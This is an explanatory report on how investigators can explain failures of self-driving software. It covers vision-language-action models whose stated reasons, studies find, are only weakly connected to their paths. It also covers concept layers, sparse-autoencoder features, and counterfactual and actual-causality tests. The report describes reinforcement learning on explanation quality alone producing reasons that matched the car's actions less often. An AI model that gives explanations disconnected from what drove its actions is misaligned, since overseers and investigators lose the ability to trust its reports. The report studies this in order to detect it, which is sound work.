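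Vision-language-action models take in images and write text before they produce a path. NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) describes one that receives camera images and a record of the car's recent movement. It writes a short reason, about 40 word fragments long, and a separate decoder then produces a path of 64 points covering the next 6.4 seconds.

The stated reason comes before the path but does not necessarily cause it, because the decoder receives the images and the car's movement as well as the words. The decoder can brake for a pedestrian because of the images alone, even if the reason also mentions her.

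The training examples don't establish that a network's stated reasons explain its actions either. NVIDIA built a set of 700,000 video segments paired with reasons written by people or other AI models. They worked from what was visible before a human driver acted and what the driver then did, and wrote a reason linking the two. They had no access to the driver's actual reasons, so the network learned to write the kind of reason an observer would give.

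NVIDIA then used reinforcement learning to improve the reasons. One reward came from an AI grader that scored each reason from 0 to 5 by comparing it with the reference answer. Another was 1 if the path matched the action described in the reason, such as slowing down or steering left, and 0 otherwise. The table shows the effect on a small version of the model.

| Training | Quality of reasons (0 to 5) | Match between reason and path (0 to 1) | Average path error |
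| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Imitation only | 3.1 | 0.62 | 2.12 m |
| With reward for good reasons | 4.5 | 0.53 | 2.19 m |
| With rewards for good reasons and matching | 4.5 | 0.85 | 1.92 m |
| With rewards for good reasons, matching and safety | 4.4 | 0.83 | 1.94 m |

When NVIDIA rewarded a network only for the quality of its stated reasons, the reasons scored higher with the grader but matched the car's path less often. A developer that improved the explanations without checking them against the driving could make them more misleading.

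The second reward restored the match between reasons and actions, but a reason can match an action without being faithful to what caused it. Suppose the car approaches a red light with a pedestrian on the crossing. The stated reason is "slow down for the pedestrian", and the car slows down. Under the rule, this counts as a match even if the car was responding only to the light. If it was, it might not brake for a pedestrian at a crossing with no light.

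*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Foutter, Cercola and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes "functional" reasoning, which improves the driving, from faithful reasoning. Alpamayo's reasons seem to be functional. In difficult scenes, a model trained to write reasons had a path error 12% lower than one trained only to produce paths. But when Foutter and colleagues compared 200 pairs of reasons from Alpamayo models before and after reinforcement learning, the path had often improved even where the reason had stayed the same or got worse.

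### Changing the images

*Lost in Fog*, by NVIDIA engineers Priyadershi and Frtunikj (2026), examined whether a change in the stated reason is at least a warning sign. They ran Alpamayo-R1 on 1,996 recorded driving scenes, then repeated each scene with the images damaged in eight ways: four levels of visual noise, two of fog, a darker image and a brighter one. For each of the 15,968 damaged versions, they checked whether the model gave the same reason, word for word, and how far the path moved.

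The reason changed in about a third of the cases. When it did, the path moved by 21.8 metres on average, compared with 4.1 metres when the reason stayed the same. This measure combines the gaps at all 64 points of the path, so the typical gap at a single point was smaller, at about 2.7 metres when the reason changed and 0.5 metres when it didn't. Priyadershi and Frtunikj count anything above 5 metres as unsafe and say it could carry a car across several lanes at highway speed. By their formula, though, 5 metres on this measure is a typical gap of only about 0.6 metres.

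When the stated reason changed, the path had made one of these larger movements 83% of the time, but the reason stayed the same in 35% of the larger movements. Changes in the reason were a less reliable sign when the images were badly damaged. Under the heaviest noise, the reason also changed in 27% of the cases in which the path had moved by less than 5 metres. The stated reasons were just as confident as before. In one example, the model's text no longer mentioned the vehicle ahead and stated that nothing needed its attention.

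An engineer could not yet use this alarm on the road, because it requires an undamaged copy of the same images for comparison. The result also doesn't show that the reason controls the path. Fog alters the images that feed both, so the reason and the path could both change without one causing the other. Priyadershi and Frtunikj themselves call the link correlational.

They also stopped the model from writing a reason at all. Its average path error rose from 2.06 to 2.33 metres, so writing a reason seemed to help. But the extra computing steps may help regardless of what the words mean, and the researchers say stronger evidence would need further controls.

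### Changing the reason itself

A more direct test edits the model's stated reason before the model produces its path, and leaves the images unchanged. *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (Manalu, Wazir and colleagues, 2026) ran this test on four driving models, including Alpamayo-R1 and the later Alpamayo-1.5. The table applies the paper's edits to an invented reason, "Slow down for the pedestrian at the crossing."

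| Edit | What the model receives instead |
| --- | --- |
| Paraphrase | "Reduce speed because someone is on the crossing." |
| Mistake | "Speed up past the pedestrian at the crossing." |
| Negation | "The path is clear, so there is no need to slow down." |
| Swap | "Move left to pass the stopped truck", taken from another scene |
| Filler | Meaningless characters of the same length |
| Deletion | Nothing |

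A model may produce a slightly different path whenever the wording changes, even if the meaning doesn't. Manalu and colleagues therefore subtracted how far the paraphrase moved the path from how far each edit moved it, which leaves roughly the effect of the meaning. They then compared this effect with that of blanking the model's cameras.

Changing the meaning of the stated reason moved the paths much less than blanking the cameras did, across the models and both collections of driving scenes. Blanking the cameras removes almost everything the car needs, so a reason could have some influence and still look small beside that. But if the stated reason were the main cause of the path, telling the model to speed up instead of slowing down should have had a large effect.

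In a second test, Manalu and colleagues edited the camera images to erase the object the model had named as its reason, then had the model write a new reason and path. If the object had mattered, both should have changed. From the two tests, they conclude that the model's stated reasons are only weakly connected to its driving.

*CausalDriveBench* (2026) tested models on the same scene with inserted reasons that called for emergency braking, a turn or hard acceleration. The models planned nearly identical paths as long as they had either the images or the car's recent movement. Removing the reason also made little difference, and the paper calls the text "functionally decorative". This does not necessarily conflict with *Lost in Fog*, where removing the reason had a small but consistent effect, increasing the path error by about 27 centimetres.

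An earlier study, *More Than Meets the Eye?* (2025), reached a similar conclusion about other models. In one test, OpenAI's GPT-4o described the scene correctly, but its path followed false information the researchers had put in the text of the prompt. The study relied partly on comparing models trained with and without written reasons. Manalu and colleagues object that such comparisons show whether learning to write reasons helps a model drive, but not whether a particular model's path depends on what it writes.

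The results of editing a model's stated reasons are fairly consistent across tests, but the tests cover only some of the available models. Manalu and colleagues did not test Alpamayo 2 Super, NVIDIA's newer model, and the designs of commercial robotaxis may differ from all of these models.

A car that ignores a false reason may also be safer. If the model writes "the road is clear" while its cameras show a pedestrian, the car should act on the images. Under Foutter and colleagues' strict definition of full faithfulness, replacing "keep lane" with "turn right" must make the car turn right, whatever the images show. A path based only on "turn right" could not follow the shape of the junction, and Elluswamy's complaint that information is lost between stages would apply here too. Some direct influence from the images is probably worth having, but it means an investigator can't treat the model's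 stated reason as a record of why the car acted.

Developers may be able to narrow the gap. Foutter and colleagues trained a separate model, Pinocchio, to check whether each step of a driving model's stated reasoning fits the scene, the previous step and the path. They then trained the driving model using Pinocchio's scores as a reward. This improved their measure of faithfulness by 4% over existing methods for aligning reasons with actions, and by 18% over training on path error alone. The resulting model also responded more to rare, artificially altered scenes. But the researchers accept that a model could pass all these checks and still compute its path in a way its stated reasoning doesn't describe.

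### Using an unreliable explanation as a lead

Defenders of these methods can reply that an explanation can help engineers find a fault without being right every time. Hosseini Azad and colleagues expect interpretable networks to make troubleshooting much faster. When a car brakes for no visible reason, engineers could start with thousands of possible causes. If a heat map highlights a shadow, they know which replay to try first.

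This is a good reply when false leads are quick to rule out. If only four in ten highlighted areas affect the steering, as in one of Kim and Canny's datasets, an engineer can replay the scene with each area removed in turn and discard the six that make no difference. In a simulator, that might take minutes. Because the evidence comes from the replays, the map only has to save time in choosing what to replay.

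Explanations are much less useful for ruling causes out. If the heat map doesn't highlight the shadow, as can happen with a gradient map when the shadow's effect is too strong, engineers may never test it. They may also stop at the first cause they confirm and miss another that would produce the same failure. In *Lost in Fog*, the path had usually moved when the stated reason changed, but an unchanged reason was poor evidence that the path had stayed the same.

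Under a rule that keeps vehicles off the road until someone can explain their decisions, a company whose cars write a sentence for every manoeuvre could appear to comply straight away. It could also train the cars to write better sentences without making them more faithful. To prevent this, a regulator would have to ask for tests like those of Manalu and colleagues on the software that failed. In the Tempe example, if the car still carried on towards Herzberg in a replay without the bicycle, the word "cyclist" in the log would not explain why.

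## Whether concepts inside a driving network can be read and tested

A car's stated reason can be false because the network doesn't have to use it when choosing a path. Some researchers therefore look inside the network for a number that rises and falls with something people can name, such as a stopped vehicle ahead. They can then change that number and see whether the planned path changes too.

Engineers can choose a list of concepts and make a driving network calculate its path from them. Or they can search a finished network's internal numbers for recurring patterns and try to name what they find. Researchers published an example of each in 2026.

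### A layer of named concepts

The built-in version is the Concept-Wrapper Network, or CW-Net, which researchers from MIT and the robotaxi developer Motional described in *Nature* in September. They started with a planner that condenses camera and lidar data into a summary of the scene and then chooses a path. According to MIT News' *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes*, they inserted a layer in the middle of the planner that converts the summary into values for concepts such as "approaching stopped vehicle" and "close to cyclist". The last stage of the planner has to use those values to decide what the car does.

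A simplified example shows why this differs from a written reason. Suppose the last stage gives each possible path a score

*S* = *w*₁*c*₁ + *w*₂*c*₂ + *w*₃*c*₃

where each *c* is the value of a concept if the car takes that path, and each *w* is a weight set in training. The car takes the path with the higher score. The numbers are invented.

| Concept | Weight | Value if the car continues | Value if the car stops |
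| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Approaching stopped vehicle | −5 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Close to cyclist | −5 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Making progress | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Score | | −2.5 | −0.5 |

The car stops, but if an engineer sets the concept "approaching stopped vehicle" to zero, the score for continuing rises to 1.5 and the car drives on. If she sets "close to cyclist" to zero instead, the car still stops. Changing the concepts shows her which one mattered without her having to rely on a verbal explanation.

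Tomov, a Motional engineer and one of the Nature paper's senior authors, calls such explanations "causally faithful" in *Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car* (2026), because the final stage acts only on the concepts. By contrast, Alpamayo-R1 can draw a path without using its written reason.

The researchers trained CW-Net on 130 million example scenes, each labelled with several concepts. They also trained it to reproduce the decisions of the planner it was added to, because reducing all the information a planner uses to a list of concepts could easily make it drive worse. Tomov reports that CW-Net's driving ability differed from that of leading driving algorithms by less than 1%.

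In a failure investigation, it matters whether CW-Net was running in the car at the time. If it was, its concepts were part of the calculation that failed. If the company added it afterwards, the concepts belong to a copy that usually makes the same decisions as the original network. Even with an average difference of 1%, the copy could differ from the original in the scene where the car failed. Engineers could replay that scene with the copy, but if the copy drives through safely, it can't explain the failure, and if it fails too, it may be failing for another reason.

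### Three unexpected stops

The team installed CW-Net in a Motional robotaxi and ran it on a private track with a safety driver. The planner was an earlier, experimental version that Tomov says had "notable gaps", so its mistakes are not evidence about Motional's current software.

In one test, the car repeatedly stopped near a traffic cone, and the safety driver assumed the cone was the reason. The display showed a high value for a stopped vehicle, although none was there. When the researchers removed the cone, the car still stopped in the same place.

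The car still stopped with the cone removed, so the cone wasn't necessary for the stop. The concept value then located the error in the planner, which was treating an empty piece of road as if it had a stopped vehicle on it. Tomov attributes the error to the planner's past training data, which is probably right, but neither that explanation nor the concept value identifies the feature of the scene responsible.

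Even so, engineers could use the concept to investigate how widespread the fault is. They could search recorded drives for every moment when the value for "approaching stopped vehicle" was high but the perception system listed none. They could then look for what the places where this happened had in common, since the car might brake unnecessarily there. Without the concept layer, they would have to wait for the car to brake to find these places.

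The Czech site Centrum.cz describes another case, in which the car kept stopping near a passenger pick-up zone and the value for "close to another vehicle" was high. When the driver moved the car relative to some parked cars, the value fell and the car drove on. This supports the explanation more directly than the cone test does, because the concept and the behaviour changed together. But moving the car also changed its view of everything else, so other things may have mattered too.

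Accounts of the third case differ. The car consistently stopped when it approached a cyclist, and the safety driver inferred that the planner was allowing for the cyclist. Yet the value for "close to cyclist" stayed low. Jalopnik's *New MIT Study Explores Improving Autonomous Driving Tech* attributes this to difficulty in detecting cyclists, and MIT News writes that the model "wasn't properly configured to detect the cyclist", but Tomov says the car did detect the cyclist.

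The Rundown's *MIT’s CW-Net helps people spot flawed reasoning in autonomous cars* gives the Nature paper's account, which reconciles most of this. The car's perception system had detected the cyclist, but the team had not configured the experimental planner to use information about cyclists. The planner produced paths that would have caused a collision, and a separate backup system braked.

Someone judging this car only by how it drove would have seen a series of safe stops. Suppose a planner misses one cyclist in 100 and a backup system independently misses one in 1,000. Together they would miss one in 100,000. If the planner can't respond to cyclists at all, the car depends on the backup and misses one in 1,000. A tester who watched 200 approaches would be unlikely to notice the fault, because a car relying on the backup alone has an 82% chance of stopping safely all 200 times.

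An ordinary log could also have exposed the problem if it recorded which system had applied the brakes. The concept display helped sooner, giving the safety driver a reason to be careful before anyone had worked out the cause. But Centrum.cz reports that the bicycle concept was less accurate than others, so a low value might have meant that the classifier was poor at recognising cyclists. The team needed the later analysis to establish that the planner was not using the information.

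### Whether people predicted the car better

The researchers also tested whether the explanations helped people anticipate what the car would do. The Rundown reports that one online study had 9 Motional experts and 30 non-experts. Another kept 99 participants after attention checks and compared concept explanations with information about the car's speed and steering. A person was driving in the public-road recordings used for this second study, so participants were not watching a car controlled by CW-Net.

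The explanations improved people's predictions, including, in the study with 99 participants, their predictions of surprising events. MIT News calls the improvement in the online studies significant but doesn't give its size. According to Centrum.cz, the explanations helped most when the car's behaviour went against people's intuition, which is consistent with the cone and cyclist examples.

Better prediction doesn't establish that an explanation is faithful. A lamp that lit up a second before the car braked would help people predict braking without explaining it. The case for CW-Net's faithfulness rests on its design and on tests that change the concepts. The studies test whether people can use the display, which matters for a safety driver. A driverless taxi has nobody on board who could brake in time, so the concepts would mainly help engineers after an incident.

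On its project page, according to The Rundown, the team describes CW-Net as a proof of concept tested in a limited set of scenarios with one type of planner. The team also cautions that drivers needed time to interpret the probabilities on the display, and that a display in a production car would have to avoid distracting them. Centrum.cz notes that the researchers have declared their ties to Motional and a patent application. The most detailed public accounts of the road tests come from the institutions that ran them.

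### Searching a finished network

Companies with end-to-end systems may not want to rebuild them around a list of concepts. In *Driving the Wrong Way*, Motzkus and Bernhard (2026) looked for concepts in two finished research models, GTRS and iPad. (Motzkus works for AUMOVIO, a German car-parts supplier.) Both models predict how well each of many possible paths would do on a driving benchmark, which covers things like collisions, staying on the road and progress. Just before scoring a path, each model condenses what it has computed about the scene and the path into a few hundred numbers.

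Each of those numbers usually responds to several unrelated things, so reading them one at a time is of little use. Motzkus and Bernhard used a sparse autoencoder, a small additional network that rewrites the list as a sum of recurring patterns:

*x* ≈ *z*₁*d*₁ + *z*₂*d*₂ + … + *z*ₘ*d*ₘ

Here *x* is the model's list of numbers, each *d* is a fixed pattern, or feature, and each *z* is the strength of that feature for the path in question. Training finds patterns that rebuild *x* as closely as possible while allowing only a few *z* values to be nonzero. Researchers hope that each feature then stands for one thing. The version Motzkus and Bernhard chose for GTRS had 256 features, of which at most 64 could be active at once.

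The autoencoder needs no labels, so it can find patterns that nobody thought to list. But people still have to work out what its features mean. Motzkus and Bernhard looked at the scenes where each feature was strongest, grouped features that tended to be active together, and traced features back to areas of the camera image. They found groups for junctions and lane markings, for following other road users, and for straight roads. Several features responded to a car ahead but differed in how sensitive they were to its distance, type and colour.

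Motzkus and Bernhard don't claim to have named every feature, and some may not match any well-defined concept. The heat maps they used for naming can also mislead, because a feature may represent lighting or weather, which have no particular location in the image. Because "car ahead" is spread over several features, an engineer who switches off one of them and sees no change can't conclude that the car ahead had no effect on the model's output.

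When the researchers removed the rear camera's images from the input to iPad, a driving model, none of its features changed. The model had apparently learned to drive without the rear camera because nothing in its training dataset, NAVSIM, rewarded using it. The researchers suspect that the same may be true of other models trained on NAVSIM. After a bad lane change, an engineer who assumed that the car was using its rear camera would look for the cause in the wrong place.

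### The car ahead and the traffic light

A feature can be active without affecting the plan. In one scene, a feature for yellow markings at left turns was strong because the car could have turned left, but it counted against the straight path the model chose. Motzkus and Bernhard measured a feature's effect by setting it to its average value, leaving the others unchanged, and calculating how much each of the model's predicted scores moved. They did this for the features that a quicker estimate had identified as influential.

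The "car ahead" features influenced the predicted collision scores much more strongly for paths that would have hit the car in front, as they should in a sensible driving model. But the same features also influenced the predicted score for obeying traffic lights. Motzkus and Bernhard think the model had learned that a vehicle close in front often means a junction with lights, and was partly relying on the vehicle instead of the light.

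Their experiment shows that the influence exists, but their explanation for it is an interpretation. Some influence may be appropriate, since a car stuck behind a stopped vehicle can't run a red light. The concern is when the light is red but no vehicle is stopped ahead, for example because none is waiting or because the driver ahead runs the light.

The benchmark results did not reveal this. GTRS scored 0.9987 out of 1 for obeying traffic lights, so a regulator looking only at that figure would have had no reason to ask for tests at empty junctions. A regulator who knows about the feature has a better idea of which tests to ask for. If the model passes them, the correlation may be harmless.

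### Switching off three features

Motzkus and Bernhard then tried to improve GTRS's driving without retraining it. They chose one feature that had a negative influence on several predicted scores and two others closely correlated with it, then set all three to zero in every scene. The table shows the effect on the benchmark, where 1 is a perfect score.

| Measure | All features active | Three features switched off |
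| --- | --- | --- |
| Overall score | 0.496 | 0.593 |
| No at-fault collisions | 0.918 | 0.972 |
| Staying on the drivable area | 0.746 | 0.875 |
| Driving in the right direction | 0.894 | 0.965 |
| Obeying traffic lights | 0.9987 | 0.9989 |
| Progress | 0.638 | 0.538 |

A repair like this would appeal to a company whose vehicles were off the road. Unlike retraining, it changes the network's behavior only in scenes where one of the three features is active, and engineers can list those scenes.

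It is weaker evidence that understanding a fault led to its repair. Motzkus and Bernhard selected the three features by their effect on the scores and don't say what any of them represents. The change also made the car more cautious in general, so part of the improvement may come from driving less far, which gives the car fewer chances to hit something or leave the road.

The baseline is also a problem. Inserting the autoencoder changes the model slightly, because the rebuilt numbers never exactly match the originals. In the chosen version they captured 99.5% of the variation, yet the overall score fell from 0.524 to 0.496. Autoencoders of the same type with other settings scored from 0.418 to 0.552 with no features switched off. Given that spread, a gain of just under 0.1 is encouraging but not conclusive. Repeatedly switching off three randomly chosen features would show how unusual that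 gain was.

### When the true factor has no name

The invented car that brakes for the shadow of a bridge might have a planner whose concept layer has entries for vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians but none for dark patches on the road. The shadow could then affect the plan only through one of the listed concepts. The display might show "approaching stopped vehicle" at 0.9. This would be faithful, since that value made the car brake, but engineers who took it literally might add more stopped vehicles to the training data without fixing the response to shadows.

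A learned dictionary of features might contain one for dark patches, if such patches were common enough in the data, but it is less useful than a fixed list when a car fails to react. Motzkus and Bernhard point out that GTRS gives a path the highest traffic-light score when there is no traffic light in the scene. A high score may therefore mean only that the model detected no evidence of a violation. A model that missed a red light would give the same score, and no active feature would reveal the error. A fixed list still displays the entry for cyclists when its value is close to zero, which is how the safety driver on Motional's track noticed the low value.

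The names on a fixed list can also be inaccurate. People could hardly label 130 million scenes by hand, so an automatic rule presumably supplied most of the labels. If a rule counts a vehicle as "close" within ten metres, the concept means roughly "within ten metres", even if a person reading the display understands it differently. The classifier also makes its own mistakes. A faithful explanation may therefore give a false picture of the road, as when one reported a non-existent vehicle near the cone.

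A concept's value is usually a number between 0 and 1, and small differences in that number can also carry information that the concept's name doesn't describe. In an invented example, "approaching stopped vehicle" is 0.70 on a dry road and 0.74 on a wet one, and the final stage has learned to brake earlier at 0.74. The plan still depends only on the listed concepts, but one of them now also indicates a wet road. Training a concept layer to copy an existing planner could encourage this, because the training favors passing on any information that improves the copy.

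That makes CW-Net's small loss of performance harder to interpret. The chosen concepts may contain nearly everything the planner needs, or their values may carry information beyond what their names describe. Engineers can test for this extra information by rounding every value to 0 or 1 and checking whether the car drives as before. If it drives much worse, the final stage was using more than whether each concept was present. Some of the extra information could be harmless, such as the classifier's confidence, so engineers would still have to find out what it was.

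Neither method has yet explained a failure in a commercial fleet. CW-Net ran on an experimental planner, and Motzkus and Bernhard tested the research models GTRS and iPad on recorded scenes. They call a full understanding of the concepts in such models, and of how those concepts interact, a "largely open research problem".

To show why its vehicle failed in terms of concepts, a company would need the concepts' values from the software version that was driving at the time. It would then have to change those values in replays of the failed scene and similar scenes, and show that the plan changed as predicted. It could start building a dictionary of features after the failure, because the autoencoder works on a finished network, but the company would need to have installed a concept layer before the vehicle went out.

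## How a claimed cause can be tested

Suppose the maker of the car that braked at the bridge tells a regulator that the shadow was the cause. Whether the claim came from a heat map, a concept value or an engineer's hunch, engineers can test it by running the software again. The table gives a test for each of the four levels of understanding.

| Level | Test | Result that would count against the claim |
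| --- | --- | --- |
| Event record | Feed the recorded sensor data to the software version that was driving. | The car drives on, so the recording or the replay lacks something that mattered. |
| Counterfactual cause | Remove the shadow and change nothing else. | The car still brakes. |
| Mechanism | Keep the shadow, but delete the false obstacle from the list that perception passes to the planner. | The car still brakes, so the shadow had another route to the brakes. |
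| Scope of the fault | Write down which untried scenes should make the car brake, then run them. | The car brakes in scenes that should be harmless, or drives through those that should stop it. |

The mechanism test in the table needs a modular system with an object list. In an end-to-end network, engineers can instead run the scene with and without the shadow and save the network's internal numbers from both runs. They then repeat the run with the shadow, but replace the numbers in one part of the network with those saved from the run without it. If the car no longer brakes, the shadow's influence passes through that part.

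Predictions about which scenes will make the car fail have to be tested on the old software. A properly repaired car should drive through every test scene, so its success can't show that the company knew where the old version would fail. The most useful scenes are those for which rival explanations lead to different predictions. If one engineer thinks the car failed because a shadow was dark and another thinks it failed because the shadow had a sharp edge, they can test the old software on a dark shadow with a blurred edge and a pale shadow with a sharp edge.

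### Necessity and sufficiency

Replays of the same scene may give different results, because a realistic simulator varies things such as sensor noise. In a hypothetical test, the old software brakes in 90 of 100 replays of the bridge scene, but in only 10 of 100 after engineers remove the shadow. The engineers also test 100 scenes that the car normally drives through without trouble. The software brakes in 2 of these scenes when they are unchanged, and in 60 after the engineers add a similar shadow.

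Necessity is the chance that a failure that happened with the shadow would not have happened without it. About 10 of the 90 failures would have happened anyway, so the shadow accounts for the other 80:

necessity = (0.90 − 0.10) / 0.90 ≈ 0.89

Sufficiency is the chance that adding the shadow makes the car fail in a scene it would otherwise have passed. The shadow added 58 failures, and the car had passed 98 scenes without it:

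sufficiency = (0.60 − 0.02) / (1 − 0.02) ≈ 0.59

Both formulas come from Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who studies causation. They assume that the engineers changed only the shadow, that the replays resemble what happens on the road, and that a shadow never prevents braking, for example by blocking glare that would have confused the camera. The last assumption makes little difference here, since without it necessity could range from 0.89 to 1 and sufficiency from 0.59 to 0.61. The small number of replays matters more. With 100 in each condition, the 95% confidence interval is roughly 0.80 to 0.94 for necessity and 0.48 to 0.68 for sufficiency.

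A regulator can use the necessity figure to predict what the repair should do. If the company has only stopped the car reacting to shadows, braking at this bridge should fall to about 10 in 100 replays, and those 10 must have another cause. If the company reports no braking at all, it has changed more than it claimed. It may have made the car slower to brake for anything, which the regulator could check by putting real obstacles under the bridge.

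The sufficiency figure helps show whether the fault can occur elsewhere on the road network. A figure of 0.59 means it can occur at places other than the bridge, so the company should look for it wherever sharp shadows fall. If the figure were 0.03, the shadow would matter only in combination with something else at the bridge, and the engineers would still have to find out what. The figure depends on which 100 scenes the testers chose, so the regulator would want to know how they chose them.

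High necessity alone is weak evidence that a factor caused the failure. The car's movement has a necessity of 1, since a parked car can't brake hard, but its sufficiency is close to zero, and it gives the engineers nothing to repair.

### When two causes are each enough

A factor can also have low necessity and still be a cause. In *Explaining Failures of Cyber-Physical Systems with Actual Causality*, Elimelech, Yaacov and colleagues (2026) give the standard example of two arsonists who each drop a lit match in a forest. Either match was enough to start the fire, so the fire would still have happened if only one arsonist had been absent. Under a test of necessity alone, neither arsonist would count as a cause.

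The same problem arose with the cones and the warning sign, either of which was enough to keep a car out of a closed lane. It would also arise if the bridge's shadow and a patch of fresh tar beside it were each enough to make the car brake.

Pearl and Joseph Halpern, another computer scientist, dealt with such cases in their theory of actual causality, which concerns the causes of one past event rather than what tends to cause events of that kind. Put simply, a set of factors caused the event if changing all of them would have prevented it but changing only some of them would not. At the bridge, that set is the shadow and the tar, and Halpern counts each as a cause.

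The formal version uses a causal model *M*, which consists of variables and equations that determine some variables from others. A context *u* supplies the starting values. The event is φ, and [*X* ← *x*′] means that an investigator forces the variables *X* to take the values *x*′. Yaacov, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Analysis of Failures of Cyber-Physical Systems with Continuous Inputs*, give a simplified form of the definition Halpern published in 2015. *X* = *x* is an actual cause of φ if it meets three conditions:

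- AC1: (*M*, *u*) ⊨ (*X* = *x*) ∧ φ. The factors had these values and the event happened.
- AC2: For some *x*′, (*M*, *u*) ⊨ [*X* ← *x*′] ¬φ. Changing the factors prevents the event.
- AC3: No smaller part of *X* satisfies AC2.

For the car, let *S* = 1 if the shadow is present, *T* = 1 if the tar is present, and let the car brake if *S* or *T* is 1. Setting *S* to 0 leaves *T* at 1, so the car still brakes and *S* alone fails AC2. *T* alone fails for the same reason. Setting both to 0 stops the braking, so the pair satisfies all three conditions.

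Halpern's full definition also lets the investigator hold other variables at the values they actually had. This helps when one cause acts before another that would have had the same effect. Elimelech and colleagues also describe two children, Suzy and Billy, throwing rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock breaks the bottle a moment before Billy's would have, so Billy's rock hits nothing. If the investigator holds that fact fixed and removes Suzy's throw, the bottle survives, so her throw was a cause and Billy's was not. In a car, the planner might brake for a shadow half a second before a backup system would have. An investigator who removed only the planner's command would still see the car brake, and could wrongly clear the planner.

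### Searching for the cause automatically

The number of replays needed to test every combination of factors doubles with each added factor, so 15 factors would need 32,768 replays. Elimelech and colleagues developed a faster search and tried it in LiteRacer, a simple simulator in which a neural network steers a car along a track with round obstacles. They collected 32 crashes on tracks with 6, 9, 12 or 15 obstacles.

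For each crash, the researchers looked for the smallest set of obstacles that would reproduce it on an otherwise empty track, which they called a sufficient explanation. The set could include only obstacles the car had observed before the crash, and the car had to hit the same obstacle as before. In one example, removing an obstacle prevented the original crash, but the car then hit a different obstacle, so the remaining obstacles did not explain the original crash.

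The algorithm first removes different groups of obstacles in random trials and uses the results to estimate each obstacle's degree of responsibility. This is 1/*k*, where *k* is the size of the smallest set that includes the obstacle and whose removal prevents the crash. An obstacle whose removal alone prevents the crash scores 1, while the shadow and the tar would score ½ each. The algorithm then adds obstacles to an empty track, starting with the most responsible, until the crash happens again. Finally, it can trim the set by testing its subsets.

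The table shows the median number of simulated runs when the algorithm began with 200 random trials.

| Obstacles | Trying every subset | Guided search without trimming | Guided search with trimming |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 6 | 64 | 205 | 237 |
| 9 | 192 | 206 | 342 |
| 12 | 1,024 | 207 | 335 |
| 15 | 1,152 | 207 | 399 |

On the simplest tracks, the guided search was a waste of effort. But on tracks with 15 obstacles, it found explanations as small as those from the exhaustive search, typically three obstacles, using about a third as many runs. Without trimming, it was even faster, but the typical explanation had seven or eight obstacles, more than half of them unnecessary.

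King's College London's press release, *Driverless cars are on the rise* (2026), claims savings of "orders of magnitude". The closest result in the paper is a saving of one order of magnitude, from a version that took 109 runs instead of 1,152. That version used only 100 random trials and no trimming, and its typical explanation had nine or ten obstacles. The savings might grow with more obstacles, but the time needed for trimming also roughly doubles with each additional obstacle left in the set.

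### Reproducing a crash and preventing it

A set of obstacles that reproduces a crash may not show how to prevent it. In *Sufficient and Necessary Causal Explanations for the Analysis of Autonomous Systems* (2026), Yaacov, Elimelech and colleagues added the idea of a necessary explanation, a minimal set of obstacles whose removal from the full scene stops the car from failing in the same way.

In one example, obstacles 3, 5 and 6 are enough to reproduce a crash, and so are obstacles 1, 5 and 6. Removing only obstacle 3 does not prevent the crash, because obstacles 1, 5 and 6 still cause it. Removing both 1 and 3 prevents it, although those two obstacles alone could not have caused it.

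The researchers tested their search on 15 types of track, 12 in LiteRacer and three in MetaDrive, a more detailed driving simulator. They used 100 crashes for each type, with 15 to 19 obstacles. Removing the obstacle the car hit would always let it avoid the crash, so they left that obstacle in place to make the search find something more informative. Their guided search needed fewer runs than an exhaustive one in every setting, from about 78% fewer on one LiteRacer track to 5% fewer on a curved road in MetaDrive.

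They also used the explanations to look for the smallest change to a scene that would prevent the crash. The program found which obstacles mattered and moved only those. They compared this with random search and with DeCaF, an earlier method that learns from past runs which scenes a car is likely to pass, and gave each method 400 simulated runs. In LiteRacer, both the program and random search prevented every crash, so understanding the cause gave no advantage in finding a change that worked, but it did lead to smaller changes. On a short, narrow, winding track with 19 obstacles, the average change was 0.42 in the simulator's units, compared with 0.67 for DeCaF and 1.03 for random search. In MetaDrive, the program also prevented more crashes than either alternative.

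Small changes are useful because they show how close an ordinary scene is to a failure. In the paper on continuous inputs, Yaacov and colleagues give an obstacle a responsibility of 1/(1 + *d*), where *d* is the smallest distance obstacles have to move to prevent the crash. The old measure counted how many obstacles had to be removed. In one crash, removing any one of five obstacles would have prevented it, so all five scored 1 under the old measure. Under the new one, their scores ranged from 0.36 to 0.90, and the three highest belonged to the obstacles that together reproduced the crash. Across both simulators, the new measure ranked the relevant obstacles nearer the top in almost every setting.

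These methods could help a regulator create tests. Once engineers know which obstacles reproduce a crash, they can keep those, vary everything else, and see whether the repaired software still crashes the car. But the methods explain a crash by what was on the road, while the company has to repair the software. They may show that a pedestrian and a parked van together cause a crash, but not why the driving policy mishandles them. A change also counts as "preventing" a crash by this definition if the car hits something else instead, so a regulator should ask what happened after each change.

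In these experiments, the small networks supplied with the simulators drove the cars among stationary obstacles. None of the three papers explains a crash on a real road or tests a commercial automated driving system.

### Sorting many failures into groups

A company may have hundreds of failures without knowing how many different causes they have. Fahmy's doctoral thesis at the University of Luxembourg, *Supporting Safety Analysis of Deep Neural Networks with Automated Debugging and Repair* (2023), describes ways to sort the camera images on which a network failed into groups. An engineer can then look at a few images from each group and work out what they have in common. For a network that checks whether a car seat is occupied, one group might contain images of child seats with a bag in them.

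A method called SAFE uses a separate image-recognition network to turn each failure image into a list of numbers, then groups images with similar lists. It requires no access to the network that failed, but it can group images that look alike for reasons that had no effect on the failure. Another method, HUDD, groups images by which parts of the failed network contributed most to its answer.

Fahmy compared 99 variants of these methods on six networks. He created failures with known causes, such as blurred images or poor lighting, so he could check whether the groups of images matched those causes. With one of the best variants, 94% of the images in an average group shared a cause, and the groups revealed 97% of the causes. That variant found every cause of more than 18% of the failure images but only 85% of the rarer causes, and no variant did well on causes of less than 5% of the images.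 If a company has 200 failure images, a dangerous fault that appears in six of them, or 3%, could easily go unnoticed.

Some of the networks performed tasks close to driving, such as predicting steering angles, but others monitored the driver's head or eyes. Real failures may also have more complicated causes than the ones Fahmy introduced.

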